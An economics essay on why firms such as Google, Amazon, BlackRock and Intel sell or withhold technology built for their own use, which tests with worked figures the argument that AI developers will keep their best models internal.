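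Suppose an hour on the Nvidia chip costs $10, while an hour on a TPU costs Google $5.60 and a customer $7. The TPU does 90 percent as much work, so an hour on it is worth $9 to whoever uses it.

| Who uses the TPU for an hour | Google's gain | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google, in place of an Nvidia chip | $3.40 | none |
| A customer, in place of an Nvidia chip | $1.40 | $2.00 |

Google gains more than twice as much from using a TPU itself as from renting it out, as long as it would otherwise have to pay for an Nvidia chip. Once it has enough TPUs for its own work, it gains $1.40 an hour from each extra one it rents out. This is a reason to start with in-house use and sell later, even though neither use makes the chip's design less valuable. The figures depend on second-hand estimates and on peak performance. SemiAnalysis thought TPUs might compare better with rival chips than peak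 figures suggest, because rival manufacturers overstate their peak figures more.

Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices. If it charged $8 an hour, a TPU would be worth only $7.20 to a customer, and Google would have little room to undercut Nvidia. But Google also buys Nvidia chips, both for its own use and for cloud customers. If competition from TPUs forced Nvidia to charge less, Google would save money on those purchases even if it sold fewer TPUs.

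### How sales make Google's own chips cheaper

Pichai told investors that selling TPUs helps Google achieve economies of scale and invest in the next generation. Designing a chip costs the same however many a company makes, so the design cost per chip falls as the company makes more.

For example, suppose a new chip costs $1 billion to design and $10,000 apiece to manufacture, and Google needs 500,000 of them. If outsiders pay the average cost of each chip they buy and nothing more, Google's own bill changes as follows:

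| Chips sold to outsiders | Average cost per chip | Google's cost for its own 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $6.00 billion |
| 500,000 | $11,000 | $5.50 billion |
| 1.5 million | $10,500 | $5.25 billion |

Google saves up to $750 million without making any profit on the sales. Additional users reduce the owner's costs here, whereas in Kyle's model they reduce its profit. The benefit is smaller if Google already uses so many chips that the design cost per chip is low. With five million chips of its own, the design would add only $200 to the cost of each, so outside customers could save Google at most $1 billion, however many chips they bought.

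### Selling chips to competitors

Some of the buyers compete with Google. Anthropic's Claude models compete with Google's Gemini models, and Meta, which now runs AI on TPUs, competes with Google for advertising. More computing power may help both companies take business from Google.

Refusing to sell to Anthropic would probably have done little to prevent this. Anthropic also trains its models on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. As with Union Carbide and ethylene glycol, a refusal would have lost Google the sale without keeping the competitor out. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so it shares in some of what the chips help Anthropic earn.

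Google's refusal to supply TPUs to Anthropic would matter more if computing power were so scarce that Anthropic could not replace them elsewhere. Supplying them would then give a competitor something it could not otherwise get, and the fee would have to make up for a larger loss to Google.

### Sharing out scarce chips

Many people can use a chip's design at once, but each chip can do a limited amount of work. Google was short of computing capacity throughout the first half of 2026, so it had to choose between its own projects and its customers. Pichai said in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand.

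Asked how Google divided its capacity, Pichai said it started with what its researchers needed to develop frontier models, then made long-range plans for businesses such as search, YouTube and the cloud. In July he repeated that frontier development came first and said that TPU sales would depend on the opportunities, the shortages and what that work required. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, nevertheless reported a $514 billion backlog of cloud business that customers had signed up for but Google had not yet delivered. These commitments limit how much capacity Google can take back.

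What Google gives up by selling a TPU depends on what is in short supply. If manufacturers cannot make enough TPUs, each one sold is one that Google cannot use. If Google has enough chips but lacks buildings or electricity, a customer that supplies its own can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Google then gives up very little by selling them outright, although it cannot take them back if its own needs grow, as it could with rented chips.

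## When firms start or stop selling technology built for themselves

Google used its TPUs internally for years before renting them out and later selling them. Amazon, BlackRock and Intel also began selling technology that grew out of their own operations, though Intel has found few buyers. By contrast, Kiva Systems, a robot maker, sold to any retailer until Amazon bought it.

### Amazon's computing business

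Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched two of its first products in 2006, S3 to store customers' data and EC2 to run their programs. Its announcement, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, priced a virtual computer at 10 cents an hour, so a start-up could run ten for a month for about $730. Before that, start-ups had spent most of their venture funding on servers and software licences, according to Fortune (2016).

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, dismissed as a myth the popular story that Amazon owned extra servers for the Christmas rush and rented them out for the rest of the year. In a statement quoted by Willison (2011), he said AWS would have used up the retailer's spare capacity within two months of its launch. The story appears in Xconomy's *Amazon’s Top Techie, Werner Vogels* (2010).

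The story also has a practical flaw. If Amazon needs 10,000 servers for most of the year and 15,000 in November and December, it has 5,000 to spare for ten months. But customers who run their websites on those 5,000 servers need them in November and December too. Amazon would have to cut those customers off or buy 5,000 more servers, and if it bought more, it would no longer be selling spare capacity. ITPro's *CeBIT 2010* (2010) reports that Vogels denied Amazon would take machines back from customers when its shops needed them.

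Benjamin Black, who worked on Amazon's infrastructure, gives a different account in CIO's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die*. Amazon was growing faster than its computer systems could handle. Black and his manager, Chris Pinkham, looked for ways to make the systems easier to run and realised that other companies might pay for the same thing. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame date Pinkham's memo on the idea to 2003. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, approved the proposal, and Pinkham led the team that built EC2.

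According to DP Tribune, that team started work in a new office in South Africa in December 2004 and drew on Amazon's skill at running reliable data centres cheaply. It did not simply open Amazon's internal system to outsiders. Computerworld's *Even Amazon.com doesn't exclusively use the cloud* explains that Amazon's own shop did not run entirely on the cloud even after AWS was selling it. *AWS at 20* (2026) notes that Amazon and some former employees disagree about how the business began, so Black's account may be incomplete. But he and Vogels agree that Amazon meant to build a new business, so AWS is only a partial example of a firm releasing technology it had kept in-house.

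Outside demand could grow far beyond Amazon's own because almost any organisation with a website or a large calculation to run was a possible customer. Vogels said the company had expected from the start that AWS might become as big as its retail business. Sharing servers among many customers also leaves fewer of them idle. For example, suppose a toy shop needs 100 servers in December, a tax adviser needs 100 in April, and each needs 20 in other months. They would need 200 servers if each bought its own, but only 120 if they shared. Renting out servers also posed little risk to Amazon's retail business, since most of the start-ups and biologists who rented them did not compete with it.

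### Kiva's robots

Kiva's robots carried shelves of goods to the workers who packed orders, which saved them from walking around the warehouse. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, claimed that the system handled two to four times as many orders an hour, according to FIU Discovery Lab's *Amazon Acquires Robot-Coordinated Order Fulfillment Company Kiva Systems For $775 Million*. Chain Store Age's *Amazon to buy Kiva Systems for $775 million* (2012) lists Gap, Staples, Office Depot and Walgreens among the customers. Kiva had no shops of its own to protect, so it could gain from selling to all of them.

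Amazon did have a retail business to protect. Its announcement of the purchase quoted Mountz as hoping to provide "even more valuable solutions", and Kiva said it would keep selling to other retailers. *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016) recounts that Amazon instead took everything Kiva made. In April 2015 Amazon renamed the company Amazon Robotics, and Kiva's support for its older customers ended. Amazon no longer sold the robots, but it invited firms that wanted them to pay for storage and shipping from its own warehouses, where the robots were used.

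Quiet Logistics, which shipped clothes for online retailers, was one of the Kiva customers that lost access to the robots. Amazon told the company in 2014 that it would have to stop using them when its contract ended, according to TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry*. Its owners could not find a replacement, so they founded a robot maker, Locus Robotics, in 2015. Bloomberg (2017) credits Amazon with driving America's warehouse operators into the robot business.

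Other suppliers also entered the market. Former Kiva executives started 6 River Systems, and Fetch Robotics built one robot to pick goods and another to carry them. GreyOrange in India, and Swisslog and Grenzebach in Europe, offered machines that moved whole shelves much as Kiva's did. But in April 2016, Swisslog was selling its version only in Europe, and 6 River had not yet shown its product in public. Four years after the sale, American retailers apparently still had few close substitutes for Kiva.

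Some invented figures show why the length of that gap matters. Suppose Kiva makes a profit of $4 million a year from supplying a retailer, whose faster deliveries then cost Amazon $6 million a year. An independent Kiva would make the sale, but if Amazon owns Kiva, the sale loses Amazon $2 million a year overall. Once the retailer can buy similar robots elsewhere, refusing to sell no longer protects Amazon, and Kiva could make perhaps $1 million a year by competing for the retailer's business. Stopping sales for ten years is therefore more profitable than continuing them only if similar robots take more than three years and four months to become available.

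Amazon may also have stopped sales because it needed the robots itself. *How Locus Robotics invented its own robot* (Siegel, 2015) reports that Amazon had 30,000 of them in its warehouses by the end of 2015. A shortage would explain why Kiva took no new orders, but it is a weaker explanation for why Quiet Logistics had to give up robots it was already using, although Amazon may have wanted the engineers who supported them. The Next Web (2012) suggested at the time of the purchase that Amazon might use Kiva against its rivals. Amazon's public statements don't settle which motive mattered more.

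Like Kiva, the robotics supplier Industrial Perception was absorbed by a large customer when Google bought it in 2013. Erik Nieves, the founder of another robotics company, told Tobe that the purchase had held back the development of robots that can see and grasp objects, because nobody outside Google could see Industrial Perception's technology any more.

### Why BlackRock can sell Aladdin to its rivals

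BlackRock, an asset manager with $15.3 trillion of clients' money, built a system called Aladdin to measure the risks in its own portfolios. It later sold the system to other asset managers, including competitors. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, BlackRock (2026) reported that revenue from technology services and subscriptions had risen 13 percent in a year. That figure includes other products, but BlackRock named Aladdin as one of the main reasons for the growth.

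A risk system estimates, for example, how much a portfolio would lose if interest rates rose. If rates rose by one percentage point, a fund with $100 million in long-term bonds might lose about $7 million, while a fund with the same amount in short-term bonds might lose $2 million. The first fund's estimate would still be $7 million if the second fund bought the same software. A trading signal, by contrast, would lose value as more funds traded on it.

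When BlackRock sells its risk system to a competitor, it may lose clients to that competitor because the system helps it control its risks better. But the competitor could buy a risk system from someone else, and investors also choose fund managers for their fees and returns. The lost business is therefore likely to be small compared with what the competitor will pay for the system.

Even a risk system can cause some crowding. If 20 funds use the same software and each must sell $500 million of bonds when its measured risk passes a limit, they could sell $10 billion on the same day. Every fund would then get a worse price, including BlackRock's. This happens only if the funds have similar holdings and limits.

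Keeping a risk system's data and calculations up to date for every kind of asset it covers costs roughly the same for one user as for a hundred, and more users will find more mistakes. Funds Society (2026) reports that investment firms are cutting the number of technology suppliers they use and choosing a few integrated platforms. This favours a seller that already has many customers and would hurt an owner that waited too long to start selling.

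A firm that runs its business on Aladdin has to trust BlackRock, a competitor, with details of what it owns. It also has to trust that BlackRock will not stop selling to competitors, as Amazon did after buying Kiva. BlackRock has a strong reason to keep that trust, since cutting off one competitor would alarm the rest.

### Intel and TSMC

For decades Intel designed and made its own processors, and it kept its best manufacturing process almost entirely for them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own design, so it could take orders from competing firms, and it combined those orders into a very large volume.

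Volume matters because chipmakers learn to prevent defects through practice. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a chip by 20 percent, a manufacturer that has made four times as many chips as its competitor (two more doublings) has costs 36 percent lower, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A manufacturer with many customers also sees a wider range of designs, some of which may expose problems that its own designs would not.

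In March 2021 Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, announced that the company would open its factories to outside customers. Intel planned five new manufacturing processes in four years. According to *KeyBanc* (Centrum.cz, 2026), a Czech article, it kept one of them for its own use and cancelled another. The last, 18A, was due by July 2025, but the first product made with it came out in early 2026. By October 2026, none of the outside orders rumoured since 2021 had led to a product on sale.

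Intel's manufacturing division still works mostly for the rest of Intel. LaPedus (2026), in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, reports that outside customers paid it $293 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 5 percent of its sales, up from $22 million a year earlier. The division lost $2.1 billion in the quarter, bringing its losses since the start of 2024 to $28 billion. If it kept half of each extra dollar of outside sales after direct costs, it would have needed another $4.2 billion of those sales to break even that quarter, about 14 times what it had. The loss fell to $1.85 billion in the third quarter, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算* (2026).

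On 18 November 2026, Gelsinger's successor, Lip-Bu Tan, said at a conference that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel has not disclosed who the customer is or how much it will buy (Rojas, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, 2026). The customer may not be new. *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (ABC Money, 2026) cites October 2025 reports that Intel had agreed to make an AI chip for Microsoft with the same process.

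Tan also said that the yield, the share of chips that work, had reached 70 percent. An analyst quoted by LaPedus had estimated it at 85 percent in the summer, compared with 90 percent for TSMC's competing process. If a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $57 at a yield of 70 percent, $47 at 85 percent and $44 at 90 percent. Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant, so nobody outside Intel can tell how far Intel is behind TSMC.

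Customers may be turning to Intel because TSMC is full. The analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC. But Intel is also short of capacity after cancelling factories in three countries, according to James (2026) in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Tan said in Intel's third-quarter results (Intel, 2026) that his immediate priority was to make more of the company's own Xeon server processors. Outside customers may therefore worry that Intel will serve itself first in a shortage. They have less reason to worry about this with TSMC, which has no chips of its own to favour.

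Intel's policy of keeping its process to itself cannot fully explain its decline, because it had the same policy during the decades when it led the industry. Rojas attributes TSMC's lead to years of delays and manufacturing setbacks at Intel. Those delays would have lost Intel outside customers too, if it had had any. Some of Intel's recent trouble comes from falling PC sales, which are unrelated to who may use its factories.

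Low volume may still have contributed to the delays, if more orders would have helped engineers find the defects sooner. Intel opened its factories to other firms in 2021, but this is a poor test because by then it was asking customers to leave a supplier with a better record. At most, the case suggests that reserving the process put the company at a greater disadvantage as the combined orders of TSMC's customers outgrew Intel's own. How much of the decline this explains is unclear.

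### What moves a firm across the line

High fixed costs force a firm to sell only if they grow faster than its own needs. If a chip factory costs $4 billion a year to own and can make a million wafers a year, a firm that needs only half of them pays $8,000 in fixed costs for each wafer it uses. If the next factory costs $8 billion a year and the firm's needs stay the same, it pays $16,000 per wafer unless it can sell the other half.

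What a firm learns from customers is most useful when their problems resemble its own. If a competitor finds a mistake in how Aladdin values a bond, BlackRock's funds that hold the same bond benefit too. Timing also matters, because customers who have adopted another system as their standard will not switch easily. Google faced this problem when programmers adopted Hadoop, and Intel faces it because its potential customers already design their chips for TSMC's processes.

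A rival's dependence on a technology gives the owner a reason to withdraw it, but only if the rival cannot soon replace it. In the licensing model, the rent dissipation effect then exceeds the revenue effect. The owner also loses less by withdrawing the technology if it can use everything it makes. After buying Kiva, Amazon had more to lose from selling the same robots than Kiva had. It could use all the robots Kiva made, and its competitors could not replace them for several years.

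An owner can lose money if customers think it might stop selling its technology, even if it never does. A retailer that remembers Kiva and buys from a competitor may ask for a longer contract or a lower price, or may pay to keep a second supplier in business.

### The failures that nobody studies

These cases have a common weakness as evidence: people mostly write about firms that became successful or famous. Imagine 100 firms that keep a technology in-house and 100 that sell a similar one:

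| Strategy | Firms that succeed | Profit of each success | Average profit of all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in-house | 10 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Sell it | 40 | $300 million | $120 million |

Selling the technology pays better on average, but anyone who studied only the successes would conclude that keeping it pays more than three times as well.

Failures are also easier to find among firms that sell their technology. A failed seller leaves customers, price lists and perhaps lawsuits over broken contracts. A trading firm that kept its algorithm secret and then closed may leave no sign that the algorithm existed. Intel is an exception because it was too large for its troubles to go unnoticed.

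A sample of firms that changed course is also biased, because it leaves out firms that did well or badly by keeping their original policy. Fosfuri's study of chemical plants partly avoids this problem because it includes firms that never licensed their process. But his figures would not include an inventor that kept a process to itself and went bankrupt before 1980.

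## The argument that AI developers will keep their best models, premise by premise

Google, Amazon and BlackRock all began selling technology that grew out of their own operations. Some writers expect AI developers to do the opposite and stop selling their best models so they can keep them for their own use.

### The case for keeping models back

One version of the argument starts with developers' finances. A developer that spends more than it earns could cut its research, but it would soon fall behind. It could charge more, but customers can easily switch to another developer's model, and an open-weight model will probably be nearly as good within a year. Customers may also become competitors. Advocates of in-house use point to Cursor, a coding tool that offers several developers' models. Cursor can see which suggested changes programmers prefer and train its own models on that data.

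These advocates conclude that a developer could earn more by using its best model itself, alone or with a partner, in the few industries where exclusive access is most profitable. They usually cite trading and drug discovery.

Big Technology bases its case on how close the competition is. If one or two developers were far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several were about equal, the profit would come from products built on the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have only a narrow lead, so their best move may be to use their newest models to build products that competitors cannot build with older ones. Big Technology admits that this would probably destroy their API revenue just as they prepared to go public. Altman rejected the idea, saying he wants to put OpenAI's best technology "in everyone's hands."

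Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider future models that can do AI research. With such a model, a developer with hundreds of human researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and its income from selling access could be small compared with the value of their work. A developer racing to be first would also want to keep the model from its competitors, and perhaps keep them from learning that it exists.

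All three versions depend on the same five premises. First, the model must be worth more when rivals lack it. Second, the developer must be able to run the business it wants to enter. Third, its lead must last long enough to exploit. Fourth, keeping the model for its own use must earn the developer more than the sales it gives up, without leaving it short of outside money. Fifth, the advantage must stay secret while the developer uses it.

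### Is a model worth more when rivals lack it?

Advocates illustrate crowding with a price gap between two bitcoin exchanges. If the gap is 1 percent and $100 million changes hands each year, a trader who spots it can make $1 million. A second trader might narrow the gap to 0.5 percent, leaving $500,000 for the two to share. As more traders arrive, the profit approaches zero.

But a model is a tool for finding such gaps, and two firms with the same tool may look in different places. Crowding is worst when every firm gives its model the same text, such as a company's earnings report, and trades on the answer within seconds. Even then, keeping the best model exclusive is worth only its advantage over the next best. Say companies publish 1,000 important reports a year, of which the models on sale misread 50 and a withheld model misreads 20. In about 30 cases, the owner of the withheld model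 knows something that other traders don't. In the rest, the owner either competes with everyone else or is wrong too.

In AI research, sharing a model instead harms its owner by helping competitors build better products. The model still writes training code just as well when a competitor has it too, but the owner later loses sales to the competitor's improved product. This is the rent dissipation effect again. Stix and colleagues think the lost sales could be enormous because AI may be a "winner takes all" market.

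They take that phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which explains it using the costs of GPT-4. Training the model cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a query costs only a few cents, so a leading developer can cheaply serve a large market before others catch up. This gives the developer a reason to sell access, because it can't capture a market without serving customers. Withholding the model makes sense only if faster research would give the developer a lead that its competitors could never close.

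The premise is weak for most office work. A model drafts a law firm's contracts just as well when a hospital uses the same model to write letters. Two law firms that compete for clients may have to pass their savings on to those clients, but a developer with no law practice can charge both firms. One advocate of in-house use also concedes that most work does not need the most intelligent model, and guesses that a new version might sell for only 20 percent more than the last.

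Given that concession, a developer might compromise by selling its second-best model to the public and keeping the best for the few uses where exclusivity is profitable.

### Why shopping centres don't run the shops

One objection is that AI developers are like the owners of shopping centres, airports and railway stations, who let units to retailers and coffee shops instead of running the shops themselves. If a specialist can make more from a unit than the landlord can, the landlord does better to charge rent. On this view, a developer likewise does better to charge for access to its model if customers can make more from it than the developer can.

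Advocates reply that a landlord who opened a café would in effect be paying itself the rent, and would earn little beyond that because cafés have low margins and many people can run one. They argue that in the few industries with much higher margins, the owner should keep the advantage for itself. They point out that nobody who had found a reliable way to beat the market would sell it to a hedge fund.

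The two sides disagree about how good an owner would be at its customers' business. Suppose a coffee chain could make $260,000 a year from a unit before rent, and pays the landlord $200,000 for it. If the landlord, who knows more about buildings than coffee, would make $150,000 by running a café there, it earns $50,000 more by letting the unit. If it could run the café as well as the chain does, it would earn $60,000 more by doing so. High margins in the customers' business therefore don't settle whether the owner should enter it.

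Renting out a model also has an advantage over renting out a shop unit. A unit holds only one shop, but a developer with enough chips can rent the same model to thousands of customers at once. The developer's own use of the model therefore has to earn more than all the fees it loses as a result. Trading is the exception, because customers using the model to trade would compete for the same profits.

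Trading is also fairly easy to enter for a company that has capital, and advocates note that many employees of AI companies used to work at trading firms. But a developer would lack established firms' experience in trading cheaply and controlling risk, and those firms could rent a model almost as good as the one the developer kept. Jane Street had 3,500 employees in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), so its revenue was about $11 million per employee. That revenue included gains on its investments, so a trading firm's high revenue per employee can come partly from sources other than intelligence.

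Big Technology expects AI developers to do well in software because established companies have old products to maintain and are slow to change. It cites Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and a ChatGPT app that includes OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. But selling a coding assistant gives outsiders access to the model. To keep the model in-house, a developer would have to use it to write, say, an accounting program and sell only the program. The developer would also need to learn what accountants want and provide customer support.

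A developer needs less help using its models for AI research than for any other purpose, because it already has the researchers, the code and the chips. No outside customer, except another AI developer, is obviously better placed to use the models this way.

### How long a lead lasts

One advocate estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by six to twelve months, and probably closer to six. The best models may have an even shorter lead over other companies' closed models. Big Technology says there may soon be five, six or seven developers at the top, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has come close to the American frontier.

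A short lead hurts a seller too, because customers will pay extra for the best model only until another matches it. But it hurts a developer that keeps its model more, if putting the model to use takes time. In the next table, a developer can charge customers an extra $400 million a month for its best model from the day it is ready. If it keeps the model instead, it makes $1 billion a month, but only after three months of preparation.

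| Length of lead | Extra income from selling | Income from own use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 6 months | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 12 months | $4.8 billion | $9.0 billion |

Selling is better if the lead is shorter than five months. But a developer that already runs a trading desk could switch it to each new model immediately, and keeping the model for its own use would then be better even with a lead of one month. A series of short leads can be as good as one long lead for a business that is ready to use each new model.

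The gain from keeping a model private also depends on whether the developer can protect its discoveries after its lead ends. If the model finds a promising medicine six months before anyone else could, the developer can patent it, and the patent will still exclude competitors after they have an equally good model. A trading pattern has no such protection, so other traders will crowd into it once models on sale can find it too.

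A critic of the argument questions whether AI developers could turn a year's head start in another business into a permanent lead when they have not done so in AI development, their own speciality. Stix and colleagues would answer that a model able to do research can extend its owner's lead, but the arithmetic supports this answer less than it seems to.

A developer might be six months ahead of a competitor that otherwise works at the same pace, and have a new model that speeds up research by a quarter. If it kept the model, it would do seven and a half months' worth of work in the next six months while the competitor did six. The gap would grow from six months' work to seven and a half. By then, however, the competitor would have a model as good as the one the developer kept. It would also work a quarter faster, so it would need six months to do the seven and a half months' work separating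 them, and the developer would still be six months ahead.

If the developer had sold the model, the competitor would have sped up immediately, and the lead would have shrunk to 4.8 months. Keeping the model therefore preserves the lead in months but does not lengthen it. The capability gap does widen, because each month now brings more progress, and that might be decisive if a slightly better model could win a whole market. Otherwise the leader needs another advantage, such as enough income to buy more chips than anyone else.

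### What own use would have to earn

Advocates of in-house use have put the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, and that of some firms at as much as $50 billion. Both figures are high for 2025. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich that non-bank trading firms made $114 billion in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024. The same growth in 2026 would bring the total to $165 billion. Jane Street was well ahead of its rivals. It had made more than $40 billion by early August 2026 and may pass $50 billion for the year. Citadel Securities, one of its nearest competitors, made about $12.2 billion in 2025, according to Anirban Sen of Reuters.

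AI developers' sales are now on the same scale. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

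| | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All non-bank trading firms | $114 billion | 2025 |
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | 2025 |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | Annualised, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | Annualised, November 2026 |

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

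The two developers' figures are not quite comparable either. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected an earlier estimate of about $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue. An unnamed person cited in *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) said the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. On that basis, OpenAI's revenue is closer to Anthropic's than the table shows.

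Trading would have to bring in about 70 percent of what all non-bank trading firms together made in 2025 to replace Anthropic's sales at the October rate. This comparison understates trading in one respect, because a developer has to run chips for its customers and probably keeps less of each dollar than a good trading firm does. If Anthropic kept half of its revenue after those costs, it would have $40.5 billion. Jane Street's profit was about 64 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, a trading business would need $63 billion in revenue to match that $40.5 billion, which is still 1.6 times Jane Street's revenue for 2025.

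A developer that kept selling its second-best model would need to earn much less from its own use of the best one. If customers pay 20 percent more for the best model, withdrawing it would reduce revenue from $81 billion to $67.5 billion. The difference of $13.5 billion is still more than Citadel Securities made from trading in 2025, but a developer might conceivably earn that much from several uses together. This also assumes that customers stay. If a third of the remaining business went to a competitor that was selling its best model, revenue would fall to $45 billion, which is $36 billion less than before the withdrawal.

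Own use therefore looks most attractive to a developer whose customers would accept an older model. With several competitors close behind, they may not.

### Doing without outside money

Renaissance removed the last outside investors from its Medallion fund once its staff could supply all of its capital. Anthropic did the reverse in November 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

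Anthropic needs the money mainly for computing. Anews reports that about $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within 12 months, which the share sale would only just cover. According to the filing cited by EconoTimes, the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. After the first year, that is roughly $120 billion a year, more than all non-bank trading firms made in 2025, so trading alone could hardly pay the bills, however good the model.

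Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is weak evidence on this point, because $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing agreements. The company still had to fund the remaining loss of about $10 billion.

The argument for in-house use partly depends on investors' money running out. One advocate expected the leading developers could raise perhaps one more large round before they had to become profitable. Anthropic's share sale shows that investors were still willing to buy, but the company's sales were growing fast. Its usage-based revenue for the nine months was $24.2 billion higher than a year earlier, and its subscription revenue was $6.5 billion higher. According to Hürriyet Daily News, investors use annualised revenue to judge demand for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A developer that withdrew its best model would lower that figure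 just when it needed to raise more money.

Google comes closer to meeting this premise because it can pay for much of its AI research with money from its other businesses. It also has more products of its own than any other developer in which to use a better model.

### Can the advantage stay secret?

Keeping a model in-house prevents competitors from training their own models on its answers. Google would not have gained this advantage by refusing to sell its TPUs, because customers can use a TPU without learning how to make one.

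How much else leaks depends on how the developer uses the model. A trading firm's orders move prices, which reveals some of what it knows, but nobody can reconstruct a model from a few thousand share purchases. Competitors can see which features to copy from an accounting program, but not how a model wrote the code so cheaply. Research is harder to hide if it leads to a product, because competitors can study the next model once it reaches customers.

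Staff may also leave and take their knowledge with them. Renaissance reduced this risk by sharing its profits with its staff. Jane Street has 3,500 employees, so larger firms can probably keep profitable secrets too, though Jane Street can limit what each person knows to a few trading signals. A general method for training better models is harder to divide up because it is useful to many researchers at once.

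A competitor could also find the same method independently, which seems a bigger threat than theft when several companies are pursuing similar research. Stix and colleagues suggest that a developer might slow its competitors by not revealing what its model can do, since a team that knows a result is possible will try harder to reproduce it. But a developer that needs investors has a reason to tell them how good its technology is.

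### Does competition favour keeping or selling?

Big Technology predicts that a narrow lead in a crowded field will push developers away from selling their models. Arora and Fosfuri's licensing model implies the opposite. In their model, a monopolist keeps its technology, but an owner with an equally matched competitor gains by licensing to a third producer, because much of the harm from the added competition falls on the existing competitor.

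The main difference is whether the developer has its own products to protect. A developer that earned all its revenue from API fees would be like the research laboratory in the licensing model, which makes no products and so loses no sales by licensing. Big Technology assumes that developers are moving into software, where they will compete with today's API customers.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year by selling its best model to software companies, whose better products then reduce the profits of the developer's own software by 20 percent. If those profits would otherwise be $5 billion, it loses $1 billion and should sell. If they would be $60 billion, it loses $12 billion and should refuse. Selling and refusing are equally profitable when they would be $50 billion. The chemical firms in Fosfuri's study fit this pattern, licensing less when they had a larger share of the product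 market. Both accounts can therefore be right at different times, because developers may sell freely while their own products are small and become more reluctant as those products grow.

Anthropic's accounts do not show how far it has moved along this path. Most of its revenue growth came from usage-based fees, but a company can charge these for its own coding assistant as well as for its API.

The two accounts also differ on what a lead does. In the licensing model, a producer with lower costs than its only competitor should share its process only if the advantage is fairly small. Take the market in which a monopolist would make $36 million:

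| Cost advantage, as a share of the highest price any customer would pay | Owner's loss from licensing its competitor | Competitor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.4 million | $5.8 million |
| 45% | $17.6 million | $15.8 million |

The owner and a competitor can agree on a fee for the technology when its advantage is small, because the competitor gains more than the owner loses, but no fee suits them both when the advantage is large. Big Technology advises the opposite, selling when the lead is long and considering withholding when it is narrow.

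The disagreement then depends on how much of the buyer's gain the seller can collect. In the first row, the owner needs 58 percent of it to break even. An API charges by the amount of text processed, so a customer planning a birthday party pays the same rate as one designing a product that will take the developer's customers. If the developer raises its price, customers can switch to another model that is nearly as good. A developer with a narrow lead may therefore collect far less than 58 percent, in which case Big Technology would be right about what the developer should do. For a developer with a long lead, the column's advice makes sense if the developer has no products that its customers would harm.

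Big Technology may still overestimate what a developer achieves by refusing to sell its best model. When Union Carbide kept its ethylene glycol process to itself, Scientific Design licensed a competing one. A software company that cannot buy Anthropic's newest model can buy OpenAI's or Google's, or wait a few months. Refusal would delay the software company's products, which helps the developer only if the first good product in a market tends to keep its customers.

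Fosfuri found that licensing began to fall at about six competing technologies, and Big Technology's five to seven leading developers would be close to that point. But chemical plants in the 1980s and 1990s are a loose guide to AI, and signing up another API customer costs far less than teaching a licensee to run a plant.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven current and four former employees of frontier AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems most capable at coding or research for internal use.

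The interviewers also asked about models that can contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected companies to release them publicly. The other six gave qualified answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

The reasons they gave overlap with the five premises:

| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
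|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Competitors would benefit from access | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 |
| The capability could spread or others could misuse it | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Developers need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | 7 |
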